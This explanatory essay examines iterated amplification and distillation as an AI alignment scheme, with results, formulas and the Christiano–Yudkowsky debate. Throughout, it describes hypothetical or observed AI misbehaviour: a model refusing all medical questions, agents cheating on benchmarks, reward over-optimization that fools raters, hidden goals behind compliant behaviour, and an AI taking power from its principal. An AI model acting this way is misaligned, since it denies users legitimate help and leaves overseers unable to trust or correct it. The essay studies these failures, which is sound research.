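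Deep Cogito's July 2025 results are also about capability and cost. Its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, matched DeepSeek R1 0528, then a leading open model, with reasoning chains 60% shorter. Training all eight models released by then had cost less than $3.5 million, including data and more than a thousand training experiments. The company attributes the shorter chains to a training signal on the reasoning as well as the final answer, which it says gave the model a better "intuition" for where to search. Distillation is meant to have this effect, but it leaves less for an overseer who relies on reading the model's reasoning, because some of the work now happens inside the network.

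Neither announcement includes an alignment test. The company released another model in November, and Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) gives benchmark scores and token counts but mentions neither alignment nor iterated amplification. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* (2026) lists no paper or training code for that model and a model card that mostly covers usage, although the entry also misidentifies the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026), v2.1 was still the company's newest model in August 2026. By then, sixteen months after it called the method an alignment strategy, Deep Cogito had apparently published no evidence that the method keeps a model aligned.

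### Written principles in place of a person

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a harder case. People write a list of principles. The model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply, criticizes its answer under one of the principles, and rewrites it. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to give the kind of answer these comparisons favour.

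The critique and the rewrite form an amplified system, since several calls to the model give a better answer than one call would. As in iterated amplification, no game result or proof checker ranks the answers. Unlike a loop that only adds computation, this one has an explicit standard for a better answer, which people chose because it describes the behaviour they want.

But those people are absent when the model applies the standard. Suppose a model takes "avoid harm" to mean that it should refuse every question about medicines. Its critiques will recommend refusals, its rewritten answers will refuse, and training will make refusals more common. H could notice the misunderstanding when reading a copy's reply and rephrase the request. With fixed principles, someone has to notice the problem in the trained model and then change the principles or the training.

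Stronger models will presumably misread fewer principles, which is an advantage of the method, but a model may understand a principle and still not follow it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about companies that train models on a written specification of how to behave. These companies can try to get the model to internalize the document, but "they can't check to see whether or not it worked". They can only observe that the model seems to comply so far.

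### The loop as a source of risk

Other writers discuss iterated amplification mainly as a way to make AI powerful quickly. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes how it might work for language models. A model such as GPT-4o would reason at length before it answers, and its successor would learn to give the same answers without that reasoning. Each round could take much less time than training a new model from scratch. Ord calls this a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own general abilities.

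Ord uses AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. After 36 hours of training, it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and a longer run levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord says the network could then no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would do, although the search was still much stronger. A loop can therefore stall well before its fixed point because the network can't learn everything the search finds. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models at all. It might level off quickly, need a larger network in each round or take years of engineering.

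If the loop did work, Ord expects that governments would find it harder to keep track of AI. The EU AI Act sets a threshold based on training computation, but a model that crosses it needs oversight only once the company deploys it. A company could run many rounds internally without anyone outside knowing how capable its best model had become. Ord therefore favours rules requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them. Ord credits Christiano with discovering the loop independently in the context of AI safety, but doesn't claim that it has any safety benefit.

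*AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, presents iterated amplification as a breakthrough in March 2027. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model think for longer, use tools and consult other AIs, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reach the same conclusions directly. The method had worked for years on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. In the story, models have become good enough at judging subjective work for the method to improve them at many other tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, and that July they postponed by a year and a half their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human coders.

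In the story, alignment comes a month after the breakthrough, as a separate job that uses different methods. The safety team partly succeeds, in that the model isn't plotting against OpenBrain, but it tries to do what looks good to the company instead of what is good. A loop that keeps whatever its judges rate highest would push a model the same way, so the forecast depends heavily on how well AI models can judge work that has no checkable answer.

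### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Experiments in 2026 tested AI models on research tasks of both kinds. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on agents that looked for ways to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. On every benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

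closed = ( score − baseline ) / ( 1 − baseline )

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 0.9 of the distance on two benchmarks and none of it on the third would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't score well while neglecting a benchmark.

For all ten problems, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception this method closed 85% of the distance, averaged over several runs, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, which the researchers couldn't do, and because their best method came from about 150 attempts.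 The agents' search resembles only half of expert iteration, because they used their discoveries to train the small models and never to train themselves.

An earlier project had a similar result. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. After 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000, they had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels.

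A score helps even with choosing experiments, which seems like a matter of judgment. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and measured how much computation their experiments needed to reach an expert's score. Each model designed its own experiments, and the same separate agent wrote the code for all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

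Models did much worse when they had to judge research ideas without running anything. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

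With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even 60% is hard to tell from guessing. The researchers' judgments were also an unreliable standard. They agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only confident judgments made after discussion, on pairs with clearly different ratings. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used few tokens and no web search. More effort might raise both the researchers' agreement and the models' scores.

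The two tests suggest that models can be excellent at research that has a score and still unreliable at judging research that doesn't, but they cover different skills, so they don't prove that the missing score explains the difference. A loop that relied on today's models to pick safety proposals would train their successors on choices that match expert opinion not much more often than chance. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to start with problems that have a benchmark.

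### What would make a loop a safety scheme

A loop can be a safety scheme even if it uses an outside score instead of a person's judgment. The automated researchers had such a score, and they made models less deceptive. That goal made the project safety work, since the same agents could have pursued a coding benchmark in the same way without the project having anything to do with safety.

A person's presence isn't enough either. If H only repeats the copies' answers, then F(A) = A for every model, however misaligned, and the loop preserves alignment and misalignment equally well. H makes a difference only by sometimes preferring an answer the copies wouldn't have given alone.

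The standard a round uses to judge one answer better than another is the feature that matters. A loop can serve as a safety scheme only if this standard matches what the overseers want, and continues to match it as the model gets better at meeting it. The second condition is hard to satisfy even with good benchmarks. When the automated researchers optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize, so Chen and colleagues used several and kept one hidden. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

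A good standard is still not enough, because it applies to the amplified system's answers, while the next round starts from the distilled model. One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought that making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach. The same discussion includes an estimate that OpenAI had only a 10% chance of being able to build an aligned general AI this way in at most five times as long as it would need without the safety restrictions.

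## What it means for distillation to preserve alignment

Ajeya Cotra, explaining Christiano's scheme, wrote that distillation must use an aligned overseer to train a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, "without introducing any misaligned optimization" or losing important parts of what the overseer values. In each round after the first, the overseer is the amplified system, so the model only learns tasks that its overseer already knows how to do.

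The claim that distillation preserves alignment is partly about how the model behaves and partly about what it is trying to do. A model can satisfy one part and fail the other, so it matters which part an argument for the scheme relies on.

### Four readings of the claim

In the weakest sense, distillation preserves alignment if the model behaves like the overseer on average. Ordinary training aims for this because its loss is an average over many questions. But a model can match the overseer on average and still fail badly on the worst input. Suppose an assistant handles 9,999 of 10,000 emails exactly as the overseer would, but pays any invoice that contains a certain odd phrase. Anyone who discovers the phrase can empty the account.

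Suppose next that an assistant answers every possible scheduling request as the overseer would, so it passes a worst-case test on those requests. It may still have a different aim. The overseer wants clients to be well served, while the assistant optimizes for high satisfaction ratings, and for scheduling both aims lead to the same answers. In the next round, H also asks copies of this assistant to draft the satisfaction survey, and they word the questions so that clients can hardly complain. A worst-case test covers only some range of inputs, and each round of the loop uses the model outside the previous range.

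A model can also share the overseer's aim and still resist correction. Christiano uses the word *corrigible* for an agent that helps people notice and fix its mistakes and leaves them in control. In Christiano's example, an AI receives an indirect definition of a person's long-term values and pursues them effectively. It would probably take power away from that person in the short term, because it could then expand faster and keep the person safer. The AI would have the right aim, but nobody could correct it if it had misunderstood the person's values.

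A model can keep the overseer's aim while behaving differently, so these readings don't fall into a neat order. For example, an assistant trying to paint a wall in the colour its user likes may guess the wrong shade of blue. Christiano says the scheme is meant to prevent only intentional catastrophic actions, not catastrophic mistakes. A distilled model is usually weaker than the amplified system it learned from, so it can't match that system's behaviour everywhere. The safety case therefore has to rest mostly on the model's aim and its corrigibility, which are much harder to measure than its agreement with the overseer.

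### The induction

Christiano's fixed-point argument treats a whole round as one step that keeps an aligned model aligned. Splitting the round into its two halves gives three premises, in which P stands for the property that the loop is supposed to preserve:

1. **Start:** A[0] has P.
2. **Amplification:** if A[n] has P, then Amplify(H, A[n]) has P.
3. **Distillation:** if Amplify(H, A[n]) has P, then A[n+1] has P.

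If all three premises hold, and P means the same thing in each, then every model in the loop has P. Training might well preserve average behaviour, which would make the distillation premise true if P means behaving well on average. The amplification premise probably needs more, because H sends the copies unusual questions and a single bad reply can spoil the final answer. If it holds only for models that behave well even on the worst input, then both premises may be true, but for different meanings of P, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

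Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disputed the amplification premise in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He argued that if good people operated the parts of a computer by hand without understanding the program, their goodness would have no effect on what the program did. Even if they could occasionally depart from the rules, they couldn't tell when doing so would help. A large tree of people who each work for a day on a fragment of a problem could be in the same position.

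Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, and that the argument had never been that aligned parts make an aligned whole. The plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without adding any, and repeat. This gives P a definite meaning, the absence of harmful optimization, but it also makes the premises harder to check, because the people in Yudkowsky's example could carry out such an optimization without knowing it. Christiano agreed that this could happen and that amplification would then have failed. He saw the disagreement as being about how far thinking can be divided up, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

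Whether the loop would have an aligned system to start from is also in dispute. Christiano has argued that the loop never has to align a very powerful system all at once, because the system in training is always only slightly smarter than the smartest aligned system already available. Shlegeris, guessing at Yudkowsky's answer, suggested that an aligned AI slightly less capable than the target would be a great help, but that nobody is likely to have one. Even the first, rather dumb model would have to come from a powerful learning process, perhaps one powerful enough to develop misaligned optimization of its own.

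### How small failures add up

The induction treats its premises as certain. Suppose instead that each round has a 1% chance of losing the property, that the rounds are independent, and that a lost property never returns. The chance of having lost it after n rounds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 39% after 50 rounds. To keep the total risk below 1% over 50 rounds, the risk in each round would have to be at most about one in 5,000.

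Errors inside the amplified system can grow much faster than this. Suppose H consults ten copies, each copy gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, and one harmful reply is enough to make the final answer harmful. The amplified system then fails 9.6% of the time. If distillation faithfully reproduces its answers, including the failures, the next amplified system fails 63% of the time and the one after that fails almost always. A very reliable starting model only delays the problem. If the starting model fails one time in a billion, the ninth round of amplification brings the failure rate to about 63%.

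In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy called *reliability amplification*. In place of one copy, the system runs three. They discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If two of the three copies are bad, the result is bad. If only one is, the other two may be able to recognize a good proposal and outvote it. Assuming that they always can, and that each copy fails independently with probability ε, the vote fails with probability

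3ε² − 2ε³

This is the same formula that showed how a vote among three copies sharpens whatever a model already tends to say, now applied to failures. Voting reduces a failure rate of 1% to 0.03%. If H then combines ten such answers, the rate rises to 0.3%, and another round of voting and combining brings it down to 0.03%. The system gets more capable and more reliable at the same time. But with these numbers, this works only if the starting failure rate is below about 3.5%. If a model starts at 5%, its failure rate rises to 7% after one round and 13% after two.

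Independent failures matter just as much. Suppose that a tenth of the 1% are failures that all three copies share. Voting can't remove those, so the failure rate after the vote is 0.12% instead of 0.03%. After H combines ten answers, it is 1.2%, slightly higher than the original 1%. A tenth seems low for copies of one model.

Voting therefore helps with failures that happen by chance. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines copies of a person who is struck by an urge to destroy the world on one day in a million. A group of such copies might want to do so on only one day in a billion, because two of them would rarely have the urge on the same day. Voting can't help with an input that makes every copy fail, such as the phrase in the invoice. For those inputs Christiano proposed *security amplification*, which splits a complicated input into pieces so small that no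 piece can carry the trigger. But each copy then sees less context, and missing context is what made a model read a request for a dance as a marriage proposal.

Christiano listed several other conditions. The copies have to be able to agree on a good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that choose different good answers can't agree, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. The copies also have to be about equally capable. With three copies, the chance that at least one is bad is nearly 3ε, and a bad copy that is much smarter than the others could win the discussion. Finally, copies that spend time criticizing each other have less time for the question.

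The last condition means that reliability has a price in capability, and Christiano worked out when the trade is worth making. Let one step of reliability amplification cut the failure rate by a factor R and cost an amount Δ of capability. Let one step of ordinary amplification raise the failure rate by a factor R′ and gain Δ′ of capability. Some mixture of the two steps improves both only if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

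Christiano called this condition quite plausible but not certain to hold. Nobody has a good way to measure the quantities in it for a real task.

### When training removes the overseer's errors

Distillation can sometimes reduce failures without voting. Suppose the model learns from ratings between 0 and 1, and the overseer gives a meaningless rating 1% of the time. These errors change an action's average rating by at most 0.01, so an action the overseer strongly disapproves of still scores badly and the model learns to avoid it. Christiano pointed out that reinforcement learning therefore has a form of reliability amplification built in.

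Richard Möhn, an independent researcher whose work Christiano funded, studied a similar effect in imitation. Möhn adapted the code from the 2018 experiment by Christiano and colleagues so that the overseer sometimes failed, and trained tiny models on easy tasks. The models learned to be more reliable than the amplified system that produced their training answers, probably because scattered errors don't form a pattern. If the overseer usually gives the right answer and its wrong answers are all different, the right answer is still the most probable one, so a network that gives its most probable answer will be correct more often than the overseer.

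This was the one encouraging result. Möhn wrote that the other results either confirmed what was already clear about the code or were useless because of mistakes. The project's main aim was to repeat the test with reinforcement learning, but Möhn left alignment research in 2020. The result also gives no reason to expect protection from consistent errors. If the overseer always makes the same mistake on the same kind of question, the network will learn that mistake like any other pattern.

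### What theory guarantees about imitation

A model that acts over many steps has a further problem, because its own mistakes affect what it sees next. Suppose an assistant learns from records of a careful accountant's work. If it files a document in the wrong folder on step 12, every later step starts from a set of folders the accountant would never have produced, so the records contain no example of what to do.

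Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

cost of model ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the extra loss can be as high as 10, compared with only 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound is tight, meaning that the loss does grow this way on some tasks.

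The square comes from training only on the expert's situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, let the model act and asked the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. Their method, DAgger, adds these answers to the training data and trains again, for many rounds. The extra cost is then about

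u · T · ε

plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the model's own situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can put a misfiled document back within a step or two, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the wrong action was to wire money to a thief, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Expert iteration in Hex already follows the same principle, since it collects positions from the network's own games. In iterated amplification, H and the copies would have to answer questions about situations that the distilled model had brought about.

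For more than a decade many researchers took the T² result to mean that plain imitation suits long tasks badly. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this conclusion was too pessimistic. They analysed training with −log p(a|s), the loss used for the chosen move in Hex and for predicting the next word in language models. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ

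shortfall ≤ 8R · log( 2|Π| / δ ) / n

The shortfall is how much less reward the model earns than the expert, n is the number of complete demonstrations, R is the largest total reward in one run of the task, and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The number of steps, T, doesn't appear directly, but if each step has its own reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

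The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. Until the model first departs from the expert, both have produced the same history, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. A run with a departure can lose at most R, however many mistakes follow the first one. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose result assumes a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead assume a given number of demonstrations and show that training with this loss makes departures rare enough. In their experiments, performance did not fall on longer tasks for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but the results for generating text were less clear.

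This result depends on assumptions that may not all hold for distillation. The number of available policies must not grow with the length of the task, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same weights at every step. The expert must also be consistent, but H is a person and won't always answer the same question in the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that if the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations may still have to grow with the square of the task's length.

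The remaining assumption, that some available policy matches the expert exactly, is the hardest to grant because distillation tries to fit a slow system into a fast network. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, never learned to play as well as its search. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when no available policy matches. One can then only hope to come within some factor C of the best available policy. They prove that C grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence for next-word prediction and for any training objective of that general kind. Other methods could in principle keep C constant, but they involve trade-offs between data and computation.

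The problem can be far worse for robots and other systems with continuous movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding errors as more benign when actions are discrete, like words or game moves, which is somewhat reassuring for language models.

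These bounds apply to alignment only to the extent that a cost function can describe it. If every step on which the model deceives its overseer had a cost of 1, for example, the theorems would limit the expected number of such steps. But they limit only an average, and they assume that no single step can be worse than 1. A model would easily satisfy them if it caused a disaster in one run in a million and acted as its overseer would in all the others.

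### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a result about rare disasters in a world that never restarts. Earlier theory assumed that a task restarts after each run, so that a driver who crashes gets a new car. Their imitator can ask the person it imitates to take over at any step.

The imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the person it imitates, weighted by how well each explains that person's past choices. At each step, it takes the leading candidates and gives every action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one leading candidate assigns 70% to paying an invoice and 30% to holding it, while the other assigns 50% to each. The imitator then pays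 with probability 50%, holds with probability 30% and asks for help with probability 20%.

As the candidate models of the agent come to agree, the imitator asks for help less often. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency whose three clients leave if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million candidates. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

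The main theorem is that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that distillation preserves alignment. If the amplified system would almost never cause a disaster, a model that imitated it in this way would also be unlikely to cause one. Unlike the bounds on average cost, the theorem doesn't require a limit on how bad the disaster could be.

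The guarantee is weak in numbers, however. For a very unlikely event with probability p under the demonstrator, the bound shrinks roughly as

1 / ( log(1/p) )³

so squaring p makes the bound only about eight times smaller. The bound on requests for help is also very loose. If all the candidates in the travel example start with equal weight, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is no limit at all over 32,768 steps. The imitator did far better in practice than the theorem promises.

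The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The true demonstrator must be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. A parameter α sets how many candidates the imitator considers, and it must be well below the true demonstrator's initial weight, which is not known in advance. The world must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. The demonstrator must also remain available for as long as the imitator acts. In iterated amplification, H and the copies would therefore have to remain available after distillation was supposed to have replaced them, though they would be needed less and less often.

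### X and only X

Yudkowsky's best-known objection to the distillation premise uses the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It's easy to test whether the program works, but no test of its solutions would reveal whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to make the machine send out mobile-phone signals. In general, one can train for a property X that is easy to check, but one wants a system optimized only for X.

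Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would avoid this problem entirely, and he found this part of Christiano's proposal exciting. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person has exactly that person's properties, whereas a system trained to win the person's approval may have learned to do so by other means. Real imitation is inexact, however, and its safety depends on the kind of error. A model that behaved precisely like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would still be fairly safe, but one that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano might do any harm that people can't detect.

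Yudkowsky calculated how hard it would be to detect such a model by comparing its predictions with real people's behaviour. Suppose an amplified system sends a quadrillion messages internally, a billion of which offer an opening for harm. If the model produces a harmful message at each opening with probability one in a million, it would produce about a thousand in all. Its predictions would still score almost as well as an honest model's, because it takes only a millionth of its probability away from the messages a person might really send. Telling the two apart with odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million samples, each a day of someone's thinking. Christiano thought a cleverer test could need only a small fixed number of samples for each bad model.

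Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Building a Go program that a scholar would mistake for the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder than building one that would beat him. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people faithfully enough for the scheme would therefore have to be very powerful already. Its builders would also have to trust it to imitate people honestly, and if they could build an AI that powerful and trustworthy, they would have little need for the scheme.

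Christiano agreed with much of this, including that perfect imitation isn't plausible, but said the scheme didn't depend on it. An imperfect imitator may "mess up all over the place" and still be aligned, as long as it does no harmful optimization. Christiano hoped to ensure this by having a smarter overseer, with some insight into the model's reasoning, look for harmful side effects of the model's actions, and by using other techniques to look for situations in which it might behave badly. Both methods depend on the induction, because the smarter overseer is the amplified system from the same loop and has to be aligned itself.

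In this reply, Christiano gave up the simplest argument for the distillation premise, that a copy of something safe is safe. The premise now depends on finding harmful optimization in a model that already gives mostly the right answers. Christiano considered both parts of the plan hard and saw no reason yet for great pessimism about either, but expected to be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if one of them turned out to be impossible.

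## What it means for distillation to transfer optimization power

Both sides of the dispute over whether distillation preserves alignment assume that the distilled model will be about as capable as the system it learned from. This assumption is easier to test than alignment, because capability shows in a model's results whatever the model is trying to do. The test needs a measure that works equally well for a network, a search and a group of model copies. One such measure is *optimization power*, which is how far a system pushes its choices towards high values of some objective, compared with a stated baseline.

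### Two ways to measure it

Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed counting it in bits. Rank all possible outcomes by the objective and note which one the system achieved. If an unoptimized process would do at least that well with probability P, the power is

log₂( 1 / P )

A one-in-a-million outcome takes 19.9 bits of optimization. *How to measure optimisation power* describes such an outcome as one that would take a million random tries to match. Turning on a switch that was equally likely to be on or off takes one bit.

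The result depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky notes that people tend not to count "obvious" solutions, even ones a chimpanzee would never find, because their minds produce them without effort. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of proposed measures, also assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. For distillation, a useful baseline is the model before the round of training, so that the bits measure what the round added.

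One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many trials a process needed. This omission makes it a poor measure of efficiency but a good one for distillation. Another commenter distinguished power, which shows in the outcomes, from effort, which is the computation used to reach them. Distillation is supposed to keep the power while removing most of the computation.

A second measure compares policies instead of outcomes. If p is the baseline policy and q the new one, the distance between them is

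KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. This measure doesn't depend on an objective, so it also includes changes unrelated to optimization. For example, a model that switched from English to French would move far from its baseline without improving at mathematics.

### The best of sixteen answers

Best-of-n sampling is one of the simplest forms of search. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward function scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Picking the best of 16 is log₂ 16 = 4 bits of selection.

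To find the distance, give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the baseline's answers that score lower. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best answer's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a policy whose KL divergence from the baseline is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. A policy that always drew from the top sixteenth of the baseline's answers would have a divergence of exactly 4 bits. The best of 16 has a lower divergence because it falls in that top sixteenth only 64% of the time.

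Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model gives one of two answers, a good one and a bad one, with equal probability. The best of 16 is almost always the good one, but the system can't move more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the baseline, however many answers it draws. The formula is accurate when every answer is rare, as with long texts. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the distance by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the best of n answers beats a single answer from the baseline at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16.

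We can then train a new model on the selected answers with the usual loss, −log p(y|Q). This loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the same probability as the best-of-16 procedure does. A model that reached this minimum would match the search's full 1.84-nat shift with one sample instead of 16. Meta fine-tuned its Llama 2 models on best-of-n answers, and several groups have since worked on distilling best-of-n into new models.

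Repeating the procedure makes it far more powerful. Each answer from the distilled model is already as good as the best of 16, so the best of 16 such answers is as good as the best of 256 from the original model. After k perfect rounds, one attempt is worth

16ᵏ

attempts by the original. Five rounds give 1,048,576, or 20 bits, although the system never drew more than 16 answers to a question at once. The model is then up to 12.9 nats from where it started.

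Real training falls short of this because the best answers are rare in the data. After one round, an answer from the original model's top millionth still appears only about 16 times in a million selections. A training set of 100,000 selections would contain one or two such answers, and the model would have to learn the right probability from them.

### When the score is a proxy

The bits measure movement towards whatever the score rewards. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers misleads the rater into scoring it above any honest answer. Best-of-16 selection then returns a misleading answer 1.6% of the time. With perfect distillation between rounds, this rises to 23% after two rounds and 98% after three. The average score also rises in every round, so each round counts as a success if judged only by the bits. Researchers call this *reward over-optimization*. Without distillation, a search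 would have to draw 4,096 answers to every question to reach the 98% rate, whereas the model distilled from the third round reaches it with one answer per question.

Some errors are less harmful. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, whether the system draws 16 answers or a million. The harm therefore depends largely on whether the proxy's worst mistakes get its highest scores.

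### Imitating a search is an optimization step

A network trained on a search's visit counts learns to copy the result of an optimization. Grill and colleagues showed that these counts approximately maximize the average value minus λ times the distance from the network's own policy.

Reinforcement learning for language models often has nearly the same objective, the average reward minus a penalty for distance from the starting model. In both cases, the penalty keeps the system closer to its baseline but reduces its gain in reward.

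In a made-up position, the network gives move A a probability of 90% and move B 10%, but the search finds values of 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. With λ at 0.1, the solution gives B 71%. A search with about 100 times as many simulations lowers λ to 0.01, which raises B's share to 97%. A network that learns the first target starts its next search with B at 71% instead of 10%.

The search reaches this solution one simulation at a time. Each simulation goes to the move for which one more visit would raise the objective fastest. If the solution stayed fixed during the search, then with A legal moves and N simulations no move's share of visits would end up further from it than

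( A − 1 ) / ( A + N )

With 30 moves and 1,600 simulations, that is 1.8 percentage points.

Grill and colleagues point out that MPO, an established reinforcement learning method, works like AlphaZero: it computes a locally improved policy and then trains the network to match it. AlphaZero's imitation step is therefore also a step of policy optimization, with the search's value estimates as the objective. If a system has optimized its answers, training a network to copy them moves the network in the same direction, so copying alone does not make distillation safer than reinforcement learning.

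Some of the search's power can be lost before training begins, because visit counts are a coarse record. A strong move that the search discovers on its last simulation has only one visit, however high its value. Grill and colleagues tested this on the video game Ms. Pac-Man by training on the exact solution instead of visit counts. This change brought most of the improvement they found with five simulations per move, but made no noticeable difference with 50.

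### How strong the network is without its search

In the Hex experiments, the first network picked the same move as the search only about half the time. Anthony and colleagues then added three more batches of 100,000 positions, which made the network 120 Elo stronger. It won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it had learned from, close enough to half that the two may be equally strong. The network matched a search of 10,000 simulations without looking ahead, even though it often chose a different move.

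However, this search was a fairly weak teacher because it relied on random rollouts, and it stayed the same while the network learned. Once the search used the network, it easily beat the plain search and was again stronger than the network alone.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from a teacher that improved along with it. Silver and colleagues rated the network alone 2,130 Elo points below the full program. If the Elo scale holds over such a large gap, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But it was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the version that had used search on 176 graphics processors to defeat the European champion Fan Hui. The 2,130-point gap overstates what distillation lost, because AlphaGo Zero searched for five seconds per move when it was rated, much longer than the 1,600-simulation searches the network learned from.

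Chess allows a closer comparison. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the value of every legal move. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these 15 billion values. To play, the network rates each legal move and chooses the one it rates highest, without considering replies. In one tournament, Ruoss and colleagues compared it with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

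| Program | Policy network alone | Network rates each legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

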